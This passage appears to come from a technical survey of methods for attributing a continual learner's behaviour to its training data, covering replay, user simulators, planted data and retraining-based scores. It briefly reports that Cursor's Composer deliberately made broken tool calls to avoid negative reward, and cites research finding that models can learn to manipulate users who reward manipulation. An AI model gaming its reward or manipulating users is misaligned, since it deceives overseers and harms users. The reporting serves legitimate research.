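A replay buffer is a store of past items that a learner trains on again alongside new ones, usually to limit forgetting. It is part of the learner and is unrelated to log replay, which is a way of rerunning the learner. Rege notes that the state of a learner with a buffer has to include the buffer's contents and the draws from it. The buffer also makes removal ambiguous. A session might be trained on and enter the buffer on Monday, then be drawn for training four more times that week. The operator can cancel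 one of those five occurrences or all of them, and if all are cancelled, the operator has to decide what replaces the session in the buffer.

Preprocessing can remove evidence of what a model learned to do. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model Composer made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. An operator who kept only the filtered data would have no record of those calls.

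The choice between log replay and recollection also affects rollbacks. A version of Composer that passed Cursor's tests in the original run might fail them in a rerun. Log replay would keep the original decision, while recollection would run the tests again.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a recording system for ordinary language-model training. For every small batch, it logged the identity and order of the items, the seed, the learning rate and the step. To test that the logs were complete, three language models were retrained from them with no data removed, which reproduced every weight and the whole optimizer state bit for bit. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights, and its logs took about 4 megabytes, while one checkpoint took 11 gigabytes. These runs used fixed text on a single graphics processor (GPU), with no users and no replay buffer, so they demonstrate only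 the first half of the list.

Using the same seeds does not guarantee the same results. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the software library that X used, warns that results can still differ between releases and between types of processor. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Some fast routines for computing gradients don't fix this order by default. Deterministic versions exist but are often slower.

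Exact replay is worth having even if an operator plans to average over several seeds and could tolerate small rounding differences, because it provides a simple test of whether the record is complete. If a rerun with nothing removed doesn't match the original, something is missing from the record.

### Removing an item from a batch

The operator also has to define how removing an item changes its batch. X left each removed item's place empty, with a weight of zero, which is the same as setting $w_t = 0$ in Rege's definition. The alternative is to repack the remaining items into full batches, which moves later items into different batches and can change the number of updates. On the 160-million-weight model, the two procedures gave different final weights for all four removal patterns X tried.

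Both procedures are valid, but repacking better suits a company that plans to retrain from scratch on its remaining data. For attribution, leaving the removed item's place empty seems preferable because it changes little besides that item's own contribution. However, if the learner averages the loss over a batch of 16, removing one item raises the weight of each of the others by 7%, so X summed the losses instead. And if a batch loses all its items, the system must skip the update, because Adam would otherwise keep moving the weights using its running averages.

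### Synthetic streams and production logs

With a synthetic stream, the designer writes the requests, the simulated users and the rules for reward. This gives complete control. The designer can plant a cause in chosen sessions, double its strength, or switch the requests from Python to Rust at session 10,000 to imitate drift. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a roadmap for recommender agents, lists this kind of control as one of the four respects in which to compare user simulators. (*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) has fidelity, observability and calibration as the others.)

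The weakness is that the designer has to guess the structure of the stream. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. The paper acknowledges that this feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but considers it plausible for certain minorities. Being plausible for a minority was enough for the paper's purpose, since the results suggest that a model may learn to manipulate even a very small group of users who reward manipulation.

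A test of attribution methods depends heavily on how penalties are assumed to be distributed among the simulated programmers. If a tenth of them give all the harsh penalties, the cause is confined to a small set of sessions, and many methods may find it. In production, the same total penalty might come in small amounts from everybody, and a method that did well in the simulation could be useless.

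A sampled production log avoids this guess because its repetition, rare items and changes in taste are all real. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a public example from the video platform Kuaishou, which inserted randomly chosen videos into users' normal feeds for two weeks and recorded 12 kinds of feedback, such as clicks and viewing time. A reduced version has about 27,000 users, 7,600 videos and 1.4 million interactions, which is small enough for repeated training.

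But a fixed log generally limits the operator to log replay effects, and the users whose records the company has deleted may well differ from the rest. Language models pose another problem. Composer learns almost entirely from its own current outputs, and Jackson and colleagues write that training on another model's outputs would add difficulty. A small model trained on Composer's logs would learn from edits it could never have written, so it would lack a central feature of the production system, which is learning from its own outputs.

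For a learner that adapts to individuals, it seems better to keep every session from a random 1% of users than to keep a random 1% of sessions, because sampling by session breaks up most users' histories.

### Real content with simulated reactions

A hybrid stream takes its content from a log and its reactions from a response model fitted to that log. When the altered learner does something new, the response model supplies a reaction, so the operator can measure recollection effects on realistic material.

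KuaiSim is a simulator of this kind, built from the KuaiRand data. At each request, the recommender sees a user's profile and recent history and offers some videos. The simulator then generates feedback and determines when the user leaves. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that the simulated clicks varied little across users, while likes depended more on a user's preferences. Such uniform clicks would be a serious flaw in a surrogate that learned from them, because no group of users could teach the recommender anything distinctive, and a cause that exists in production would be missing from the surrogate.

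Another hybrid, in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), generates training feedback with one model of KuaiRand's users and evaluates the recommender with a different one. This makes it harder for the recommender to score well by exploiting one model's quirks. Both models still only simulate people, so the scores do not measure real engagement.

In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked a simulator more thoroughly. They rebuilt the pages of a large Asian shopping platform from 64,729 real sessions by 11,010 users. A simulated shopper can scroll, add to the cart, buy, or open any product on the screen, including products the real user ignored. The simulator is a small language model trained on the recorded sessions.

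The simulator first received the recorded state at each step and predicted the shopper's next action, matching the real action 32% of the time. It then acted freely until the session ended, and its sessions were compared with real ones on measures such as session length and purchases. Human judges also looked at 200 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to identify the simulated one. They succeeded less often with this simulator than with three others.

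The most relevant check used a production A/B test in which the platform gave two groups of users different ranking systems. Zhao and colleagues ran the same two systems on simulated shoppers and compared the difference in click rates with the real one. Their simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference. Customer-R1, an earlier simulator, predicted single actions almost as well (31%) but reproduced only 19% of the difference. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference, at 158% and 215% of its real size.

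The A/B test is the only one of these checks that measures how people react when the learner changes, which recollection depends on. A simulator would understate the gap between log replay and recollection if its users reacted too little to a change, and overstate it if they reacted too much. The evidence comes from a single comparison of two ranking systems, so the 71% may not hold for other changes.

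Simulated users for language models have a similar problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike and too positive in their feedback, and they lacked realistic frustration. This flaw is especially serious for the Composer problem, because the suspected cause is how harshly some users react to bad edits.

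Fitting the user simulator to logs helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same model further trained on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When 283 people compared the assistants, the one trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance, though it had earned higher rewards from its simulated partner. The one trained with the WildChat simulator won 58%.

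This is a stricter test than asking whether a simulator resembles real users, because a surrogate has to learn realistically. *SimulatorArena* (2025), for example, reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between its best simulators' ratings of assistants and people's ratings, but we can infer little from that about what a learner would pick up from thousands of such simulated users.

### Planting a cause

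A designer who controls the stream can plant data with a known role and see whether an attribution method finds it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) does this with FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles. Three language models wrote the articles about people, places and things that should not exist, and a filter removed titles that seemed to match something real. Li and colleagues then trained nine language models on the collection for three passes and asked them questions that only the articles could answer. An attribution method must find the article behind each answer.

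Li and colleagues made the task harder by adding variants of the articles. Some repeat an article's facts in different words. Others, called anti-documents, keep its topic, style and much of its wording, but delete or change the facts that the questions are about. A method that matches only topics should rank an anti-document highly, which would be wrong. For plain questions, the best text-matching method ranked a correct source in its top ten 56% of the time, and a ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for the task did so 77% of the time. For indirectly worded questions, these figures fell to 12% and 18%.

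FakeWiki's answer key records which documents contain a fact, not how the model would change if it were retrained without them. Suppose the original article and two paraphrases each suffice to teach a model the fact. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, but removing all three would make the model lose the answer. FakeWiki counts each of the three as correct. An anti-document, which contains a changed version of the fact, may make the right answer less likely. Its retraining effect would then be negative, but the benchmark treats it as a distractor. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not a definitive causal claim about training.

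Planting is therefore most useful when combined with retraining. For the small editing agent, the designer could match the harsh users' 2,000 sessions with 2,000 decoys that have similar requests and equally angry messages but ordinary rewards. The designer could then retrain the agent without each set in turn. If the reward rule makes questions the safe choice with every user, deleting the harsh sessions might only delay the habit of asking them.

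### What to preserve when shrinking the system

A surrogate has to be smaller than the production system, but some properties should stay the same because they affect how long an item's influence lasts or which methods can detect it.

| Property | What to match | What a mismatch could change |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | The optimizer, and whether the learner trains on its own outputs | How an item's effect spreads to later steps |
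| Architecture family | The type of network, with fewer or narrower layers | Whether scores carry over, since proxies have failed across architectures |
| Passes over the data | Often a single pass for a live stream | How many chances each item has to influence the learner |
| New and old data | The share of each batch that comes from old data | How quickly early items lose their influence |
| Feedback delay | The delay in updates, rather than in hours | Which version of the learner receives the lesson |
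| Place of learning | Weights, adapter, embedding table or external memory | Which attribution methods apply at all |

Small experiments often repeat their data because they have so little. X's run on a 1-billion-weight model made five passes over the data, and FakeWiki training made three. After five passes, the learner has trained on each item five times, so removing one occurrence leaves four others to make up for it. A single pass over a longer stream better imitates a system that trains on each interaction once.

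Replaying old data has a similar effect. If a fraction $r$ of every batch comes from a replay buffer, the learner reuses each new item an average of $r/(1-r)$ times over a long run. This average is 0.25 at $r = 0.2$ and 1 at $r = 0.5$.

Feedback delay is easy to get wrong because the surrogate has a shorter training cycle than the production system. Composer's users respond within about an hour and its training cycle takes five hours, so most feedback arrives before the next version does. If the small agent had to wait 40 sessions for each reaction, it would update two or three times before the reaction arrived. The surrogate also needs to copy the production system's rule for recording feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small open version of online learning for code completion, in which an editor plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if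 the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the programmer makes another edit.

Composer's training adjusts all the model's weights. Other systems change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside a fixed model. Recommenders commonly keep an embedding table with a row of numbers for each user or video, so one user's clicks may mainly affect a few rows. An external memory is a store of text that the model consults when it answers. Deleting an entry removes its direct effect without retraining. TracIn and influence functions can't score the entry in their usual form because they need a gradient for each training item.

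Composer's large batches are almost impossible to preserve in a small learner. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer needs them because user feedback is noisy. In a batch of 16, one session has far more weight than it would in one of Composer's batches. Removing a group of sessions that makes up the same share of the data in both systems is probably a fairer comparison than removing one session from each.

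### What 500 runs cost

Bae and colleagues tested attribution methods on 100 random subsets of the training data, retraining on each subset between 5 and 100 times with different random seeds. The smallest version of this design takes $100 \times 5 = 500$ runs. X's timings suggest roughly how long these would take, since each run trained on about 20,000 sequences of text.

| Model | One run | 500 runs on one GPU |
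|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 6 minutes | 51 hours |
| 1 billion weights | 29 minutes | 10 days |
| 2.8 billion weights | 53 minutes | 18 days |

The largest model ran on a faster GPU than the other two. The runs are independent, so ten GPUs would finish in a tenth of the time. These figures cover only training. Recollection also requires the learner to write new replies and the simulated users to react to them. Suh and colleagues' main simulators had 14 billion weights, nearly 90 times as many as the small editing agent, so the simulated users could easily take more compute than the learner.

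Snapshots can save some of this work. If an item first enters training at step $k$ of $T$, the runs with and without it are identical up to that point. The operator can load a snapshot from just before step $k$ and run only the remaining steps, about $(T-k)/T$ of the total. In one of X's tests, the removed items all came late in training, so the rerun started from step 750 of 1,266 and repeated 41% of the steps.

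Random subsets spoil this, because the rerun must start before the earliest removed item. X shows that if $m$ removed items lie at random positions in a single pass, the expected fraction to rerun is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

This is half the run for one item, 95% for 20 items, and 99.99% for a random half of the 20,000 sessions, so all 500 runs would effectively be full runs.

The operator could instead draw the random subsets only from the last 2,000 sessions. Five full runs, one per seed, would provide the snapshots, and each of the 500 reruns would cover a tenth of the stream. The total would equal 55 full runs, or under six hours at the smallest size. Removing ten equal time windows one at a time saves less, because the reruns add up to 5.5 full runs per seed instead of 10.

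Removing data only from the end of the stream saves compute, but it tests the methods only on recent data, whose effects later training has had little time to shrink or enlarge. A method that ignores the order of the data might pass this test and still fail on sessions from the beginning of the stream. If compute is limited, it is probably better to use a smaller model and remove data from throughout the stream than to use a larger model and test only the end.

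## How is an attribution method scored against retraining?

The reruns measure the learner's behaviour under every altered training history, but an attribution method scores single items. Most tests therefore predict the effect of a group of items by adding up the items' scores.

### The linear datamodeling score

Bae and colleagues compute the LDS by a procedure from *TRAK* (2023), the paper behind the method of that name. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, each with the same fraction $\alpha$ of the items. Train on each subset $R$ times with different random seeds $\xi_r$, and average the behaviour:

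$$\bar f(S_j) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\big(z_q, \theta(S_j; \xi_r)\big).$$

Then compare these averages with the summed scores:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z_q, z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

Here $\tau(z_q, z)$ is the score of item $z$ for the query, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the numbers' ranks instead of their values. An LDS of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the same order as the measured one, and 0 means that the two orders were uncorrelated. A positive score has to mean that the item raises $f$. The leave-one-out effect $\tau_{\text{LOO}}$ is negative for such an item, so it needs its sign reversed before summing.

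Suppose six users taught the small editing agent, and let $f$ be how often the agent asks a question when it should edit. An attribution method gives the users' sessions total scores of 5 (A), 3 (B), 2 (C), 1 (D), 0 (E) and −1 (F). The operator retrains the agent on five subsets of three users each.

| Users kept | Summed score | Measured rate of questions | Rank by score | Rank by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
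| A, B, D | 9 | 31% | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, F | 6 | 34% | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, E | 5 | 24% | 3 | 4 |
| A, E, F | 4 | 27% | 4 | 3 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 18% | 5 | 5 |

Four of the ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences $d_j^2$ add up to 4. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{120} = 0.8.$$

A method that guessed would score at least this well about one time in fifteen, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings of five subsets do. With 100 subsets, a guessing method's score on a single query is usually within about 0.1 of zero. Bae and colleagues averaged the LDS over as many as 2,000 queries and resampled their subsets to get error bars. An operator who wants to explain one habit should average only over queries that show it, such as a few hundred risky edit requests, since a good average over unrelated requests could hide a failure on these.

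The LDS has a practical advantage over other retraining tests, which is that the same reruns can be used to score every method.

### Removing the highest-scoring items

An operator would mostly act on the few items at the top of a method's list, and random subsets say little about those. A subset-removal test checks them directly. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ items that a method scores highest. The test measures

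$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(z_q, \theta(D \setminus T_k; \xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(z_q, \theta(D; \xi))\big],$$

and the better method is the one whose $T_k$ changes the behaviour more in the predicted direction.

Bae and colleagues used a version of this test for classifiers. They picked 100 test examples that the model classified correctly under all five seeds, removed the top $k$ training items for each, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the model got the example wrong. With six values of $k$, this takes up to 1,800 retrainings per method, although they stopped early once an example had flipped. As a control, they removed random items of the same class as the test example. The editing agent needs a similar control, because if deleting the 200 top-ranked rejections reduces the habit no more than deleting 200 random ones, the result shows only that rejections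 matter, not that the method identifies which ones matter most.

The two tests can rank methods differently. On one image task, Source did not have the highest LDS when the methods pooled several models, but it did best on the removal test. The removal test seems more relevant for an operator who plans to delete data, but it requires separate retraining runs for each method, so it makes sense to shortlist methods with the LDS first.

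### Why removing one item is a poor test

Leave-one-out is the most literal check on an attribution score. Because training is random, the measurable version is an average over seeds:

$$\tau_{\text{ELOO}} = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(z_q, \theta(D \setminus \{z_m\}; \xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(z_q, \theta(D; \xi))\big].$$

Leave-one-out scoring corresponds to an LDS in which every subset lacks just one item. When Bae and colleagues computed that LDS, the correlation dropped sharply for every method they tested, including methods that had done well when more items were removed.

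The most likely reason is that one item changes a neural network less than a new random seed does. Suppose removing a session changes how often the agent asks questions by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. The operator would need about 1,570 runs with the session and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore describes leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken. In its experiments, common attribution methods gave quite a good approximation of the distribution of models retrained without an item, even though predicting any single retrained model would not have been feasible.

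Noise may not be the only reason influence-function estimates disagree with retraining results. Rege recounts earlier work showing that practical influence-function calculations can estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, roughly how a model would respond if it had to stay close to its trained weights. Extra runs would remove the noise but not this mismatch.

Bae and colleagues warn that if we take the shortcut of training the finished model a little longer without the item, the result may mostly reflect the extra training, especially if the model hadn't converged. This warning fully applies to a continual learner, which never stops at a converged state.

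### How seed noise caps the score

Even a perfect attribution method cannot reach an LDS of 1 if the measurements are noisy. Suppose the true average behaviour varies between subsets with a variance of 1, and behaviour varies between seeds with a variance of 4. Averaging over $R$ seeds reduces the seed variance to $4/R$. The share of the measured variance that comes from the data, called the reliability, is then

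$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/R}.$$

If a method predicted every true average exactly, its Pearson (unranked) correlation with the measurements would equal the square root of the reliability, which is 0.45 for $R = 1$ and 0.91 for $R = 20$. The square root only approximates the rank correlation. If the predictions and the measurements both follow normal distributions, the maximum rank correlation at $R = 1$ is 0.43.

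The size of the removal matters even more than the number of repeats. If effects add up, the variance between random subsets is proportional to $k(N-k)$, where $k$ is the number of items removed from $N$. Going from half of the agent's 20,000 sessions to a single session cuts the signal variance by a factor of 5,000 and leaves the seed variance where it was. Starting from the same variances of 1 and 4 for the random half, the caps are:

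| Sessions removed | $R = 1$ | $R = 20$ | $R = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The variances are invented, but Bae and colleagues saw a collapse like the one in the bottom row. They also found that the LDS of several methods improved as they increased $R$, so they used the largest feasible number, which was 100 for small regression tasks but only 5 for language models. An LDS of 0.4 on both a language task and a regression task therefore doesn't necessarily mean equally good attribution.

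An operator can estimate the cap from the reruns by splitting each subset's repeats into two halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two sets of averages across subsets. If this correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full average is $2r/(1+r)$. With 20 repeats and the variances above, each half has a reliability of 0.71, so $r$ should be near 0.71 and the reliability of the full average near 0.83. Dividing a method's score by 0.91, the square root of 0.83, gives a rough estimate of what it would have scored without noise.

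The correction doesn't change the order of the methods, because they all share the same cap. But a low cap brings their scores closer together, which can make real differences between methods hard to distinguish from sampling error. Using the same $R$ seeds for every subset helps somewhat, because any effect a seed has equally on all subsets cancels out when they are compared.

### A single example, measured directly

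Sharing seeds works best when two runs differ in only one place. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used this to measure the effect of a single training example on a language model. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 (124 million weights) from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four versions for each of eight seeds. Versions with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch for three of the versions and left the fourth version's batch unchanged. Each of the three received a different 194-token passage in its new row. One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training text, one was about an invented subject, Gizmo Harrington, and one was made of random characters.

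Fifty steps later, the models had learned the passages. Those that had seen the Harrington passage predicted it better than those that had seen the Nicol passage, by 0.039 nats per token. On the Nicol passage, the models that had seen it did better by 0.044 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and 0.039 nats is about 4% more probability on each correct token.) The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds in both comparisons.

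At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. This is good evidence of forgetting for the Harrington passage, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a final effect of 0.025 nats, and an effect that had stayed at 0.039 would probably have been detected. For the Nicol passage, the study had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.079 nats, so an effect of 0.044 could have remained undetected.

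The threshold rose because pairing works less well as the runs drift apart. The published figures imply that the standard error of the paired difference grew from 0.003 to 0.008 nats for Harrington and from 0.004 to 0.024 for Nicol. By the end, the weights of a changed run and its unchanged twin were 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. Random characters pushed the weights as far apart as English prose did, so weight distance is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

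Speck and Shepard added these exploratory measurements of the passages after registering their main comparison. The measurements cover one model size and one pair of passages, taken when only 2% of training was complete. One group of changed runs differed from its unchanged twins by 0.052 nats on a passage it had never seen, again for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift common to all the changed runs. An operator who wants to know what one session taught the editing agent should therefore compare removing that session with removing another from the same batch, as well as with removing nothing.

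### One run or the average run

The production system came from a single training run, while the usual LDS compares attribution scores with behaviour averaged over many possible runs. Zhang and colleagues consider this a limitation of the LDS because it tests attribution for a way of training rather than for a particular trained model. TracIn and similar methods use checkpoints from a single run, so scoring them against an average may test them on a task they weren't designed for.

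Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two targets. If $\hat f$ is a method's prediction for some choice of training data and $f$ the behaviour of one model trained on it, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(f)}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

No method can remove the second term while the seed varies. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. This makes $f$ a deterministic function of the data, so the irreducible error is zero. The question is then how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

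MAGIC uses exact unrolling to predict how removing training data would change a single training run. In tests that removed a random 1% of a small classifier's training images, it reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Part of that gap may come from the choice of target, because a method that perfectly predicted the average run could still miss effects specific to a single run. By contrast, averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds gives perfect predictions of the average.

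The single-run question has a useful answer only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an item's weight roughly doubles the effect of that change. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but that small modifications can often make them smooth. If the surrogate needs such a modification and the production system lacks it, a high score on the surrogate may be misleading.

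An operator with one production model could sensibly test a method against both targets. The operator would take the scores from a single surrogate run, since production will also supply only one, and compare them with the effects of rerunning it with its own seeds and with the average effects over many seeds. The comparison should be repeated for several surrogate runs. A method that does well only against the average effects can still support a claim about what this kind of training tends to teach, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that certain sessions produced the habit in the deployed model.

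Fixed seeds suit log replay better than recollection. In recollection, once the altered agent writes a different reply, the simulated user responds to different text, and the same random number no longer corresponds to the same event. Recollection effects are also averages over possible futures, so the operator should estimate them over many seeds.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out that the LDS tests only whether a method predicts changes in the mean. In a small regression problem in the same paper, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. For the editing agent, removing some group of sessions might leave the average rate of questions at 20% but change how runs differ, so that a few ask far too often instead of all asking slightly too often. The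 paper proposes computing the same rank correlation on changes in variance, or on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Five repeats per subset are too few to estimate either well.

### Scoring on a stream

Random subsets of items are a natural choice of what to remove from a fixed dataset. In a continual learner, an operator is more likely to ask about a week, a customer or a kind of feedback, and the reruns can remove any of these as a unit.

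| What to remove | Example for the editing agent | What can mislead the score |
|---|---|---|
| Single occurrences | One session's update, with later draws from the buffer left in | The effect is usually smaller than the noise |
| Time windows | 50 windows of 400 sessions | Age alone may put the windows in the right order |
| Users | All sessions from each of 200 users | The number of sessions per user may be enough to rank them |
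| Feedback types | All rejections, or all timeouts | There are too few types for a rank correlation |

For windows and users, the LDS works as before, with a random half of the groups removed in each rerun. The middle rows of the table also need a trivial baseline. If later training erases most of the effect of earlier sessions, scoring each session only by its age would give a good LDS for time windows without using any gradients. An attribution method has to beat this baseline or be tested on windows of similar age. With only three or four feedback types, it is simpler to remove each in turn and compare the predicted and measured changes directly.

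The date of measurement also has to be part of the result. For a group of sessions $G$ and an update $s$ after they occurred, define

$$\Delta(G, s) = F\big(\theta_s^{-G}\big) - F\big(\theta_s\big),$$

where $\theta_s^{-G}$ is the state of the learner at update $s$ after a rerun without $G$. Suppose the operator removes sessions from around update 300 of the agent's 1,250. The rerun passes through updates 350, 500 and 800 on its way to the end, so measuring the behaviour at each of them costs some evaluation but no further training. The result is an LDS for each delay.

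Speck and Shepard's study shows why a method should be scored at several delays, since it may do well at one and badly at another. For the Harrington passage, a method that predicted no effect would have been about right at the last step but wrong fifty steps after the passage appeared. Production has no last step, so if users complain about a habit on a Thursday, the relevant score is the one for delays that match the time between the suspect sessions and that Thursday.

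### From ranks to effect sizes

The LDS ignores the scale of the scores. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and from a standard influence-function method had the wrong order of magnitude, and they had to rescale the predictions to fit them on the same plot as the measured losses.

The simplest repair is to fit a line. For the five subsets in the worked example, least squares gives

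$$\text{rate of questions} \approx 19\% + 1.6\% \times \text{summed score}.$$

This line predicts that removing user A, who has a score of 5, would cut the rate by about 8 percentage points. That estimate is doubtful because all five reruns used half the users, while the deployed agent learned from all six. The six scores sum to 10, for which the line predicts a rate of 35%. If the deployed agent asks questions 50% of the time, the prediction is 15 percentage points too low for the one training history the operator wants to explain.

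The fit therefore needs a test on removals it didn't use. The operator can fit the line on half the reruns and predict the rest, then try harder cases, such as groups of a different size, another delay, and a surrogate trained on a fresh stream. For these, the useful results are how often the predicted sign is right, the typical error in percentage points, and whether the mapping predicts better than assuming the same average effect for every group. Seed noise will produce some error even if the mapping is perfect. With a seed variance of 4 and 20 repeats, the typical error can't fall below about 0.45, the square root of 4/20.

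Removing data can also have a nonlinear effect. Because MAGIC extrapolates from tiny changes, its predictions worsened as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, from 1% up to 20%. Predictions for the editing agent could be even worse. If a few hundred harsh rejections are enough to teach it to ask questions, deleting half of the 2,000 harsh sessions might change almost nothing, while deleting all of them might end the habit. A sum of fixed scores can't represent this, and a curve fitted to small removals wouldn't reveal it. The operator therefore has to include some large removals in the experiment, especially of the groups that a method ranks highest.

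### Tests that avoid retraining

Many evaluations of attribution for language models skip retraining because it takes too much compute. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead built their benchmark, *DATE-LM*, around applications of attribution. They argue that even the LDS needs hundreds of retrainings, which is infeasible for larger models, and that it doesn't show whether a method is useful in an application.

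The benchmark has three tasks. In data selection, a method picks training examples, and a model is trained briefly on them and then evaluated on standard tests. In toxicity filtering, the method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In factual attribution, it must find the training text that supports a fact, and Jiao and colleagues paraphrased some of the text so that matching words wouldn't be enough to find it.

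No method was best on every task. On some tasks, simple alternatives that don't attempt attribution, including a language model that classifies text, did as well or better. The filtering task became much harder when Jiao and colleagues added safe conversations that looked like unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests.

The classifier's success shows that a method can do well at filtering by finding the right items without measuring their effects, which is also a weakness of the class-matching and FakeWiki tests. Jiao and colleagues checked that adding the unsafe examples as a group made models behave less safely, but the filtering score counts those examples equally, whether they did most of the damage or none. Data selection involves training, but its score reflects the general ability of a model trained on the whole chosen set. None of the three tasks tests whether a method can estimate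 how large an effect was or how long it lasted.

Text search and a classifier are still worth including in the experiment on the editing agent. Both can score every session, so the operator can compute their LDS from the same reruns with almost no extra computation. If an attribution method fails to beat them, its much greater need for gradients and checkpoints isn't justified.

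## Which methods have predicted retraining effects in small sequential learners?

To test their method, Source, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers in two stages and measured what the first stage had contributed to the finished model. This is the published experiment closest to the one planned for the editing agent. Other experiments study a single training run on fixed data, or a learner that gathers its own data for a round or two.

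### Source and the two-stage tests

Source approximates unrolling, in which each later update multiplies an item's shift in the weights by $I - \eta H$. Within a segment of training, Bae and colleagues replace the Hessians with their average, $\bar H$. Over $K$ updates at an average learning rate $\eta$, the product of these factors becomes

$$(I - \eta \bar H)^K \approx e^{-\eta K \bar H}.$$

In a direction where the loss has curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ of any shift present at the start of the segment remains at the end. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$ updates, about 90% of the shift remains where the curvature is 0.01, and about 0.005% remains where it is 1. Later training therefore erases the effects of earlier training in sharply curved directions and mostly preserves them in flat ones.

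For an item in the first of two stages, Source estimates the effect of removal as

$$\text{change in } f \approx \frac{1}{N_1}\, \nabla f^\top\, e^{-\eta_2 K_2 \bar H_2} \left(I - e^{-\eta_1 K_1 \bar H_1}\right) \bar H_1^{-1}\, \bar g_1.$$

The subscripts indicate the stage, $N_1$ is the number of items in the first stage, and $\bar g_1$ is the item's gradient averaged over the checkpoints from that stage. Everything to the right of the first exponential estimates how far the item had moved the weights by the end of stage one. The first exponential gives the fraction of that movement that remains after stage two.

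Ordinary influence functions have no survival factor. If an operator computes them on the two datasets combined, a first-stage item and a second-stage item with the same gradient at the final weights get the same score, even if second-stage training has erased nearly all of the first item's effect.

With only one segment, Source is close to an influence function with damping $1/(\eta K)$, which is 0.1 in the example above. This formula is convenient because damping otherwise has to be tuned.

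Bae and colleagues ran the two-stage test on two tasks. In RotatedMNIST, a small three-layer network trained for 20 passes over handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 passes over digits rotated by 30 degrees. In PACS, a pretrained image classifier (ResNet-50) trained for 30 passes over cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 over art paintings. The queries were test images of the same kind as the second-stage data, and each method attributed the final model's behaviour on them to first-stage images. Each task took 2,000 retrainings, with 20 seeds for each of 100 random subsets.

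Source outperformed similarity search, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. Across these two tasks and two others that Bae and colleagues chose to be hard for influence functions, Source's scores from a single run were typically better than the other methods' scores from ten runs. On RotatedMNIST, they also removed the images each method scored highest and retrained. Removing Source's images caused more errors than removing the other methods' images, and Source's lead was larger than on ordinary single-stage tasks.

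The comparison may be slightly unfair to influence functions. Bae and colleagues set the damping for influence functions to $10^{-8}$, in line with TRAK's usual practice of using none. In the experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues described earlier, more damping tripled the score of one version of influence functions. A tuned baseline might have done better here too, though it still could not have accounted for what the second stage erased.

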